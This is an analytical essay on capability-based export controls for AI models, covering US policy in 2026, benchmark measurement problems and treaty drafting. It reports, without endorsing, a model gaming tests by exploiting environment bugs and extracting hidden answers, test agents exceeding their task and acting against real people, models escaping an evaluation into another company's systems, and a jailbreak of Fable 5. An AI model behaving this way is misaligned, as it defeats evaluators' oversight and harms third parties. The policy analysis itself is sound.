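Several companies had set capability thresholds for their models before any law required it. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI classed a model as "High" in cybersecurity if it removed existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A "Critical" model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world systems without human help. OpenAI committed to having safeguards in place before releasing a High model, and during development for a Critical one. Anthropic's policy at the time had a threshold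 for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

Unlike compute thresholds, these thresholds describe the danger itself. But "reasonably well-defended" and "significantly help" are not quantities. The company that wants to sell the model also chooses the tests and judges the results.

### Executive Order 14409 and the NSA's benchmark

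The American government set out to make that judgement itself on 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, makes the designation after consulting other officials.

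The order has no compute threshold or published parameter. Designation has few legal consequences. Developers may ask whether a model is covered and may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom they choose together with the government. These partners might include operators of critical infrastructure, which could use the model to find and fix their own weaknesses. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, Trump called off the signing of an earlier order because he didn't want the government to slow innovation.

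The government finished the voluntary framework by its deadline of 1 August. Two days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The White House also kept the framework itself private, although it is unclassified and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

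It was still unpublished on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), and there has been no sign of a release since. Companies are nevertheless using it. In early September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had submitted its Astra model for review and called the process "productive". CBS News reported that neither side has to publish the result of a review or even confirm that one took place.

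Secrecy has a plausible justification, since a published benchmark would show foreign governments which attacks American officials fear most, and a developer could train a model to do badly on it. But secrecy prevents developers from classifying their own models, as exporters of machine tools can do with their products, so they have to ask the government whether a model is covered.

A coalition of groups from the left and the right wants the government to publish the framework, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Stan points out that the companies that have read the rules are the big ones, and that the preview largely left out open-source developers. Those developers may need the rules most, because they can't recall published weights if the government objects afterwards.

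The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's Director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no outside expert can catch a mistake. This objection would hold even if the threshold had to stay secret. The article proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments, because they have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. The agencies would still make the final decision, though an extra assessor would add time and cost. The article also recommends that NIST, the government's measurement institute, publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, since the order contains none.

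The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. A model that was poor at hacking but good at designing pathogens would not be a covered frontier model. Researchers at IAPS, an AI policy think tank, want the designation to also consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, and a model's ability to speed up AI research. One of them, Theo Bearman, wants the NSA to consider models that companies use internally and never intend to release. The voluntary framework gives the government access before a release to partners, so a model with no planned release has no date from which to count back the 30 days.

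### Two models, by name

Ten days after Trump signed the order, while the benchmark was still unwritten, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two models by name. In a letter dated 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before exporting "the Mythos or Fable models" to any destination, or giving them to any foreign person "wherever located". He also threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times based on a copy of the letter. American rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the letter also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees.

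Lutnick gave no reason for the restrictions. Anthropic believed the government had acted after learning of a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards, for Fable 5. That model was a version of Mythos that Anthropic had blocked from carrying out cybersecurity tasks. The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq (2026), cited press reports that an American company had told senior officials about the jailbreak. It reportedly unlocked the model's unrestricted ability to find unknown software flaws and write working attacks on them.

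Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off for everybody. It called the order disproportionate, arguing that a "narrow potential jailbreak" did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard to the whole industry would essentially halt new releases. Whether the order was disproportionate depends on facts that neither side has published. If the jailbreak gave any user the full hacking ability of Mythos, Fable's safeguards no longer separated the two models, and the government had grounds to treat them alike. If it worked only for a few narrow tasks, Anthropic's objection is strong.

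On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He did not mention Fable 5, the version with more safeguards. On 30 June, the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on both models after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

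Also on 26 June, another developer said it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request. The government had published no order to that company. Conner calls the American arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. The June letter helps explain why, because a developer that declines a voluntary review now knows that the government has been willing to stop a release by other means.

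Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is the power to require licences where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown doubts that these stretch as far as the letter did:

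- Export rules define "technology" as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not identify the item. BIS's earlier control had covered a model's weights, not the model.
- Anthropic's customers use its models remotely and never receive the weights. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had taken the view that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands.
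- The rule on military intelligence applies to particular countries, but the licence requirement covered every foreigner in the world.

Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but objects to the scope of the remedy. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter, arguing, among other things, that it exceeded the government's statutory authority.

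The letter's definition was also less complete than the one in Nvidia's 2022 letter, which covered future chips as fast as the A100. Lutnick's requirement depended on the names Mythos and Fable, so it did not cover a rival's model with the same hacking ability or, arguably, a successor that Anthropic sold under a new name. Mayer Brown suggests that once BIS has identified the technical parameters that concern it, it could publish an entry in 0Y521, a holding category on the US list for items that have no permanent entry yet. Every developer could then see where the threshold lies.

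## Can an AI capability be measured as range or accuracy is?

BIS would need a parameter before it could publish an entry for AI models in 0Y521. The repeatability of a machine tool meets four requirements for a usable parameter. ISO 230-2 fixes the method of measurement, two laboratories that follow it should get nearly the same result, the scale in micrometres can still distinguish machines as they improve, and the precision it measures is what a maker of centrifuge parts needs. Tests of AI models meet these requirements only in part.

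### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying moves. The foundation behind the games found that people can solve all of them. When the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the model scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

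The difference came from the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every developer's models, and it lets the model keep only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model works on a problem before it acts.

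| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

A rule covering every model that scores at least 80% would cover Astra at every effort level with one harness and at none with the other. Testers also could not assume that more effort gives a better score, since with the Standard harness Astra scored lower at low effort than with no reasoning.

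Journalists widely compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, although the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that TNW's own coverage made the same comparison. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described how much the set-up affected Sol's scores.

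ARC Prize now publishes one score that compares models under equal conditions and another that measures what a model can do with its maker's tools. The MTCR calculates a missile's range with full tanks on the best trajectory, and by that logic a control on dangerous capabilities should use the higher score. But the regulator would then test each developer's models in a different set-up.

### How to score cheating

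METR, a research non-profit, measures models by the length of the software tasks they can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. The 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it expects a model to succeed half the time. In March 2026 METR (2026) set out the curve it fits to the results, which is equivalent to

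p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 10 hours and β is 1, the model has a 91% chance of success on a one-hour task and a 20% chance on a 40-hour one.

In June, METR (2026) could not settle on a value of h for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had often cheated, by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbade. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result depended on how METR scored such attempts:

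| Cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

METR's usual rule, which lowers a model's score for cheating, makes sense for measuring software skills. It makes less sense for a control on hacking, because a model that breaks into the test to find the answers is showing much the same ability that worries governments. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so fixing the scoring rule would not be enough.

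### Errors in the questions

Test material can contain errors. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems written by experts, and its hardest part is called Tier 4. On 12 June 2026 the research group Epoch AI released a second version after finding errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 135 and removed 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). The ranking of models stayed similar but scores rose across the board, according to the group's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

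Suppose a model solved 20 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems, or 40%. If the correction marked six more of its answers right, and the seven problems removed from Tier 4 included none it had solved, its score would rise to 26 out of 43, or 60%. A 50% threshold would then cover the model even though it had not changed. Drafters would have to choose between dated and undated references to the benchmark, as they do when they cite ISO standards.

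### Scales that run out

METR says its measurements of time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it had until the autumn of 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a similar problem with its shorter hacking tasks, the longest of which would take an expert 12 hours. AISI reported in May, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, that only six of these tasks take eight hours or more and that Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

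AISI got these results with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per task. The limit is deliberately low because, without it, recent models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. This is like part-filling missiles' tanks because the test range is too short, then using the distances only to compare the missiles.

Models reached or neared the maximum score on several public tests within months. The best score on the corrected Tier 4 was 88% in June, and OpenAI reported 98% for Astra in September. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, a piece of browser software, into working attacks. Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%, according to the software developer Simon Willison.

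Harder tests may not last either. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into the network. On 1 December it announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into it the first time AISI used the test, as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports.

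A test's upper limit does not affect a threshold well below it. A rule that covers models with a time horizon of four hours or more still works when the best models are too capable for the test to measure. The problem arises when governments want to raise the threshold, as they repeatedly did for computers, and have no test that can measure the higher level.

METR extended its scale on 20 November with new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, models designed new AI tests, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Such work cannot be scored automatically, so a longer scale may depend more on graders' opinions.

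### Three successes in ten, or six

A test also has to give similar results when someone repeats it. One AISI test simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, which AISI thinks would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In May, AISI reported that a later checkpoint (saved version) of the same model had done so in 6 of 10.

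Imagine a rule that covers any model able to complete this attack at least half the time. The April version seems to be outside it and the May version inside. But ten attempts give only a rough idea of how often a model would succeed over thousands. Statisticians express the uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of 100 repeated experiments. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, is

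(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the share of successes, n is the number of attempts and z is 1.96.

- For 3 of 10 this gives (0.492 ± 0.343) / 1.384, or 11% to 60%.
- For 6 of 10 it gives (0.792 ± 0.359) / 1.384, or 31% to 83%.

Both intervals include 50%, so the threshold cannot separate the two versions. If the nine successes had been spread randomly across the twenty attempts, the newer version would have had six or more 18% of the time. The newer version was probably better, because it also completed a second simulated attack that the April version failed, but the two counts alone are not enough to prove it.

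Cases at either end are clearer. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed a 32-step attack once in ten attempts. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 attempts.

| Model and test | Successes | 95% interval | Against a 50% threshold |
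|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, 32-step attack | 1 of 10 | 2% to 40% | Below |
| Mythos Preview in April, 32-step attack | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% | Undecided |
| Mythos Preview in May, 32-step attack | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% | Undecided |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 76% to 100% | Above |

More attempts narrow the interval. With 60 successes in 100, it runs from 50.2% to 69.1%, just above the 50% threshold. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost $168, so a hundred would cost about $17,000, which a government can afford. A model that succeeded 52% of the time would need about 2,400 attempts, and for such close cases a rule has to specify whether an uncertain result counts as meeting the threshold. Extra attempts don't resolve uncertainty about the harness or the scoring of cheats, because the interval covers only random variation between runs in one set-up.

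### Why a test result is a lower bound

A model that fails a test may succeed with a better prompt, more tools or more tokens. On the 32-step attack, Mythos Preview was still getting further as AISI raised the budget to its limit of 100 million tokens. Further training can help too, as the May checkpoint probably shows. AISI called its December results "a floor, not a ceiling", even though it had already switched off the models' safeguards against hacking.

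The experts who assessed Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missile could use engineering data to work out what it could do beyond what its test flights had shown. Nobody knows how to calculate an AI model's highest possible score from its weights, so a regulator can be fairly confident that a model has a capability if it passes a test, but not that it lacks the capability if it fails. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, advise setting thresholds with a margin of safety to allow for such uncertainty. A rule aimed at models that succeed half the time might therefore apply from a success rate of 20%.

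A score is a lower bound on a model's capability only if the test is sound. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes an error in Zero Energy's router that let the models reach protected systems more easily than AISI had intended. The network was also easier to attack because AISI had turned off a Windows security feature that worked badly in the simulation.

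### From a score to a harm

A missile's range is linked quite directly to harm, since a missile that flies 300 km can hit a city 300 km away. A hacking test result is less directly linked to harm. Neither the 32-step attack nor Zero Energy had human defenders, and Zero Energy was small, with no cloud services or real users. The British government's cybersecurity centre warned that GPT-6.2 Astra's success did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. Epoch AI records a similar sceptical argument, that GPT-5.5 equalled Mythos Preview on various hacking tests and its release brought no catastrophe. That is weak reassurance, because safeguards and users' choices may explain why no catastrophe followed.

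There is also evidence that hacking ability shown in tests carries over to real systems. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how, in July 2026, OpenAI models being tested with reduced safeguards found a previously unknown flaw and reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. So a high score on a hacking test is a reason for concern, but it doesn't show how likely an attack is or how much damage it would probably do.

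The gap may be larger for ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that models handle much shorter tasks at those companies than METR's chart suggests. METR says its tasks are cleaner than real jobs.

A more basic objection, which Lewis (2026) raises in *General capability*, is that no AI test has equal units. Each extra degree Celsius means the same amount of extra heat, but ten more points on an AI test may mean a small improvement or a huge one. This matters less for a threshold, which only needs a test that ranks models in the right order. But it makes a margin of safety hard to choose, because nobody knows how much capability lies between scores of 20% and 50%.

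### What already works

Tests with fixed, published procedures rank models fairly well. Epoch AI gives every model the same prompt, tools and limit of one million tokens, and publishes a log of its corrections. ARC Prize publishes its testing code. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI reported scores on ARC Prize's tests in 2025, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Competitors can therefore agree on a common test without a treaty.

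Different tests also tend to give broadly similar results. In February AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and METR's separate software tasks implied a doubling time of 4.2 months. Governments can also run tests together. In July the British and American institutes published joint results for Kimi K3, with 95% confidence intervals, in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 was well behind the best closed models both on ExploitBench and in the 32-step attack. Outsiders can check and criticise results like these, but not those from the classified American benchmark.

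Epoch AI has made only 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems public, because developers could train their models on published answers. But OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, although METR says the review did not change the report's conclusions. Makers of machine tools also supply their own figures, but a customer or an official can buy the machine and measure its performance.

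## Which drafting techniques could carry over to AI models?

Tests can rank AI models but cannot yet show the most a model could do. A drafter who wants to control models by capability therefore has to decide how far to rely on a test and which older drafting techniques can make up for its weaknesses.

### Training compute as a filter or as the definition

A threshold on training compute is the easiest technique to transfer, because several governments already have one. The dispute is over whether the threshold should define dangerous models or only identify models to examine.

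The best argument for using compute as the definition is that developers can know how much they will use before training starts. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the full text of MIRI's draft treaty, say they would prefer to limit what trained models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it. A treaty that forbids dangerous training runs needs a threshold that developers can check before starting one. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) adds that training compute and results on standard benchmarks have a correlation above 95%. That supports using compute as a rough filter more than as a definition, since a correlation across models of very different sizes can be that high even if two models of the same size differ substantially.

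De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, calls compute "a screen, not a definition of risk". Developers can arrange their training to stay under a compute threshold, better algorithms can produce equally capable models with less compute, and a small amount of further training can change what a model does without crossing the threshold. Existing proposals suggest that nobody knows where to set it. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found suggested treaty thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold spread.

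Aarne and Petrie reply that better algorithms usually also help developers with a lot of compute, so the largest training runs should keep producing the most capable models. They argue that those developers can then use their models to defend against weaker ones, and that governments need to govern only the most capable models at any given time.

This works if the danger is relative, but not if a hospital's network is as badly protected in 2028 as in 2026, because a model that could break into it in 2026 will still be able to, and will be cheaper to train. Cheaper training is also harder to police. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, and may miss smaller ones.

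Which techniques carry over depends on what the rule controls. A ban on training has to use compute, because there is no model to test yet. An export control applies to a finished model, so officials can test it and use compute only to decide which developers must submit a model. An inaccurate compute threshold then does less harm, because a developer it covers by mistake has to submit its model for testing but does not need a licence.

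### Trading training compute against running compute

Under the MTCR, officials are supposed to consider whether a missile could trade payload for range. AI developers can make similar trades between spending more on training, letting a finished model work longer on each problem, and giving it better tools. The MTCR's principle of judging an item by the best combination it can achieve, whatever its maker advertises, therefore carries over well.

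The missile calculation does not carry over to AI models. An engineer can work out a missile's range with a 500 kg payload from its mass and exhaust speed, but nobody has an equation that converts the compute used to run a model into training compute. Researchers even disagree about whether a compute threshold should count anything beyond initial training, according to Scholefield and colleagues.

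Repeated attempts are an exception, because simple probability can estimate their effect. Kimi K3 completed AISI's 32-step attack once in ten attempts, with 100 million tokens for each. If its true success rate is 10% and the attempts are independent, seven attempts give a 52% chance (1 − 0.9^7) of at least one success. An attacker with Kimi K3 and 700 million tokens would then do about as well as one with 100 million tokens and a model that succeeds half the time. This overstates the attacker's chances if defenders notice the first failure, as real ones might. Still, a success rate means little unless the rule also fixes the total token budget, much as the MTCR fixes the payload at 500 kg.

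### Citing a test by edition

Drafters could cite a specific edition of a hacking test, as machine-tool entries do with ISO 230-2, because test settings can change. In one series of hacking tasks, AISI gave older models an average of ten runs each and newer ones five. It set a limit of 2.5 million tokens in that series and 50 million in another. Researchers can reasonably vary these settings as long as they report them, but if a legal definition cited only "AISI's test", a model's result could depend on which settings were used.

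Three features of ISO 230-2 would not carry over to AI models, including its openness. If AISI published a simulated network in full, developers could train a model on it, so the authority would have to publish the procedure but keep the network private.

Freezing the edition of a test keeps it constant for machine tools, but makes a hacking test gradually easier. AISI's Zero Energy network, for example, ran software with security updates from before September 2026, according to Help Net Security. A later model may have learned from its training data about flaws discovered after those updates, which would make the same network easier to attack.

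The last is availability. Any competent laboratory can run ISO 230-2, while a hacking test may have only one operator. In August 2026 AISI reported that agents in one of its tests had gone beyond their assigned task and acted against real people. It paused its highest-risk hacking tests, and on 1 October it said it could resume most of its work (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). If a control had depended on those tests, nobody could have classified a new model during the pause.

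### Design intent and function

The term "specially designed" suits the software around a model better than the model itself. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group built a control program around a commercial coding agent, which did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work against roughly thirty organisations. An official could easily show that the group designed the control program for break-ins, but the agent was a product for programmers. The control program was also the easiest part to replace, since most of the tools were simple and open source.

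A developer can also produce a model that is good at hacking without trying to. The two models that broke into Zero Energy are general-purpose language models. Scher and colleagues similarly point out that the international ban on lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently is not meant to stop anyone from making such a laser by accident.

Design intent is more useful for fine-tuned models. A company that trains a model further on thousands of working attacks leaves evidence of its intent in the training data and instructions, like the contracts and drawings that BIS asks for when it classifies an aircraft part. But a firm that tests its clients' defences might train the same model, and Wassenaar's members ran into this problem with intrusion software. A simpler rule would leave intent out and presume that any further-trained version of a covered model is covered until somebody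 has tested it.

Function-based wording describes the danger directly, as the Australia Group's controls on genes do. Anthropic's policy, for example, has had a category for "the ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". Experts could disagree about what counts as "significantly". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the policy at only 25% on how quantitative its thresholds were. Even the most precise threshold, on speeding up AI development, had no stated method of measurement.

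BIS made the gene entry workable by presuming that a gene with a suspicious sequence is functional. An AI rule could likewise presume that a model has the dangerous function if it passes a named test. The developer should be able to rebut the presumption, because a model can pass the test without having the function. Scholefield and colleagues give the example of a model that answers biology questions well but may still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon.

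### A purpose rule for a mostly lawful technology

The CWC bans every toxic chemical unless its holder intends it for permitted purposes. Some scholars want to regulate AI in a similar way. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends the treaty as a model because it works even where harmful use is hard to tell from legitimate use. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) notes that under the law of war, states regulate chemical and biological agents because of their effects. It argues that states should regulate AI systems by their intended use and foreseeable effects rather than by the hardware used to train them.

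The main difficulty is that a model's work looks the same whoever benefits from it. As Aarne and Petrie point out, maliciousness is not an intrinsic property of a computation. Searching a network for flaws, for example, helps both its owner and an attacker. The spies in the 2025 campaign told the agent that it was doing defensive testing.

The Chemical Weapons Convention guards against false claims of purpose by requiring that the types and quantities of chemicals fit the claimed purpose. The limit on quantities is hard to apply to AI models because nobody can say how many tokens an honest security firm needs. The limit on types carries over a little better. A security tester has a use for a model without safeguards against helping with hacking, and can show written permission from the network's owner, while an accountant has no use for such a model.

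The CWC's ban applies to everyone, but only holders of listed chemicals and owners of certain plants must make declarations and admit inspectors. A waterworks that buys chlorine files no reports. An AI treaty could put those duties on large data centres and on developers whose models had passed a test. This would address the objection critics could raise that most people use AI lawfully and a ban with exceptions would put everybody under suspicion. MIRI's draft also removes the need to prove intent. If inspectors find that a developer has trained a model above the limits without permission, the parties assume that it is trying to build superintelligence.

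A rule based on purpose does not address accidents. OpenAI was running a legitimate evaluation in July 2026 when its models got out of the test and into Hugging Face's systems. Woodward and Rogoyski think a substantial share of the near-term risk lies in how companies deploy and contain their models. A ban on harmful purposes would therefore be a poor way to decide which models need a licence, though it is worth having as a backstop against spies and criminals.

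### Named models

Listing controlled items by name works when the items don't change. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 named the warships that each country had to scrap, and nobody could quickly turn one of them into a different ship. An AI model can improve under the same name. Mythos Preview did better in AISI's tests in May 2026 than in April, and AISI remarked that notable jumps in capability do not always need a new release.

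Drafters could instead identify a model's weights file by its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. But changing a single weight would change the hash, so a developer could escape the rule with a trivial edit.

Naming a specific model in an order is still the quickest way to stop one release, provided that the order expires soon. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, worries that a series of such orders can become a rule that nobody has debated. He notes that American officials already test models before release, but that no published standard links the results to a restriction.

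### Secret thresholds and rulings on request

The case for keeping the American threshold for "covered frontier models" secret is that foreign governments could learn from a published one and developers could cheat on it. De Mooy replies that under export controls, governments have long published thresholds, such as key length for encryption or speed for computers, so that companies knew their duties, while keeping their own methods of assessment classified. She wants developers to be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether the government will review the model.

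Her comparison holds only in part, because a manufacturer knows the key length of its product, but a developer cannot know a model's hacking score until the model exists. A published capability threshold therefore cannot give the certainty she asks for, though a published compute filter can. Publishing the filter, the type of capability and the success rate that counts would leave only the test network secret. This would address most of the concern about foreign governments and some of the concern about cheating.

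If the test stays secret, developers need a way to ask for a ruling. De Mooy proposes a maximum period, a fixed set of possible outcomes, written reasons and an appeal to another authority, which resemble the better features of commodity classification. She would also require the government to let the release go ahead if it misses the deadline. Testing need not take long. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, so ten runs one after another would take about 18 days, and parallel runs would take much less.

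A ruling on an AI model goes out of date faster than one on a machine, because it can only cover the version the laboratory tested, with the tools the laboratory had. A developer that updates a model every month might need a new ruling every month.

### Changing the threshold in time

The CWC's simplified procedure takes about a year even when nobody objects. At the pace AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of hacking tasks that models can complete would grow nearly sixfold in that time.

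The proposals in Scholefield and colleagues' review range from an annual meeting in Geneva to revision "every couple of months". MIRI's draft lets the head of its technical body change a threshold immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it. This avoids the delay of consensus without forcing either government to accept a permanent rule it opposes.

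A procedure for temporary changes would be harder to copy in an informal group such as Wassenaar, whose secretariat cannot change the lists. Members would first have to agree to apply a temporary change, and many would need new domestic powers to do so. The test could also cause delays, because a network like Zero Energy takes months to build. Work on the next edition therefore has to start long before the current one stops being useful.

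### An illustrative clause

The clause below is an illustration written for this reference, in the form of an entry on a shared export control list. No government or organisation has proposed it. It uses AISI's 32-step attack because AISI and its American counterpart have published results for several models. A government worried only about well-defended networks would choose something closer to Zero Energy.

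1. Threshold: This entry covers the weights of any AI model that can complete the reference attack in at least 20% of attempts. Publishing the weights counts as exporting them.
2. Test method: The reference attack is the 2026 edition of the 32-step simulated attack on a company network. A laboratory that the licensing authority has approved makes 20 attempts, each with a limit of 100 million tokens. If eight or more succeed, the entry covers the model. If none succeeds, it does not. Otherwise the laboratory makes 80 more attempts, and the entry covers the model if at least 20 of the 100 succeed. Developers must submit every model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.
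3. Elicitation: The laboratory switches off the model's safeguards and uses the developer's own tools wherever they raise the score. A success by a route that the designers of the test did not foresee still counts. If anyone trains a covered model further, the new version is covered until the laboratory has tested it.
4. Release: The entry does not cover weights that anyone can already lawfully download, or a model that succeeds no more often than such weights do.
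5. Revision: Member governments review the threshold and the edition every six months, and the existing ones continue until all members agree on a change. The secretariat may change either immediately, for up to 30 days, if delay would endanger security. While the laboratory cannot run the test, models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP need a licence.

The threshold is 20% because the concern is models that succeed half the time, and a test result is only a lower bound on what a model can do. Testing stops early if a model fails all 20 attempts or succeeds in eight or more, because a model with a true success rate of exactly 20% has about a 1% chance of the first result and about a 3% chance of the second. Any result in between leads to the longer test.

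The revision rule keeps the old threshold in force if members can't agree on a new one. A threshold that expired unless renewed would push governments to keep it up to date, but it would let any member end the control by refusing to renew it.

### Three models

The clause would clearly cover the version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested in May 2026. That version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and if those were the first half of the 20, it would need only two more successes. A model with a true success rate of 50% would get at least two in ten more attempts about 99% of the time. The April version, which succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, would probably need the longer test. If its true rate is 30%, the clause's low threshold would almost certainly cover it too, while a 50% threshold would leave its status unclear.

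GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, clearly falls outside the definition. NIST reports that it reached step 11 of the 32 on average, and the only earlier models NIST lists as having completed the attack are closed. If it fails all 20 attempts, the test stops there. The release note would exclude it anyway, because anyone can download it.

Kimi K3 is the borderline case. It succeeded once in ten attempts, so it cannot fail all 20, and it would need seven successes in the next ten to be covered straight away. It would almost certainly go to the longer test. Since one success is already in hand, it would need at least 19 more in the other 90 attempts. The chance of that depends on its true success rate:

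| True success rate | Chance that the clause covers the model |
|---|---|
| 10% | Under 1% |
| 20% | About 44% |
| 30% | About 98% |

The laboratory would have had little time, because Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes published their ten attempts on 23 July and said that the hosting arrangement had limited which tests they could run. Once the weights were published, the release note would exempt every copy from control. Before then, because Moonshot is a Chinese company, only China could have enforced the clause, and it belongs to neither Wassenaar nor the MTCR.

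The release note reflects one side of a dispute that Hoefer describes. Some people would control a model only if it adds to what an adversary could already do, arguing that controlling a widely available capability costs the exporter's country a lot and denies an enemy almost nothing. Others would control any model with the dangerous capability, arguing that nobody can take a capability back once it has spread, and that proof that the model adds something new may come too late. Hoefer expects officials to drift towards the second approach because it is easier to administer.

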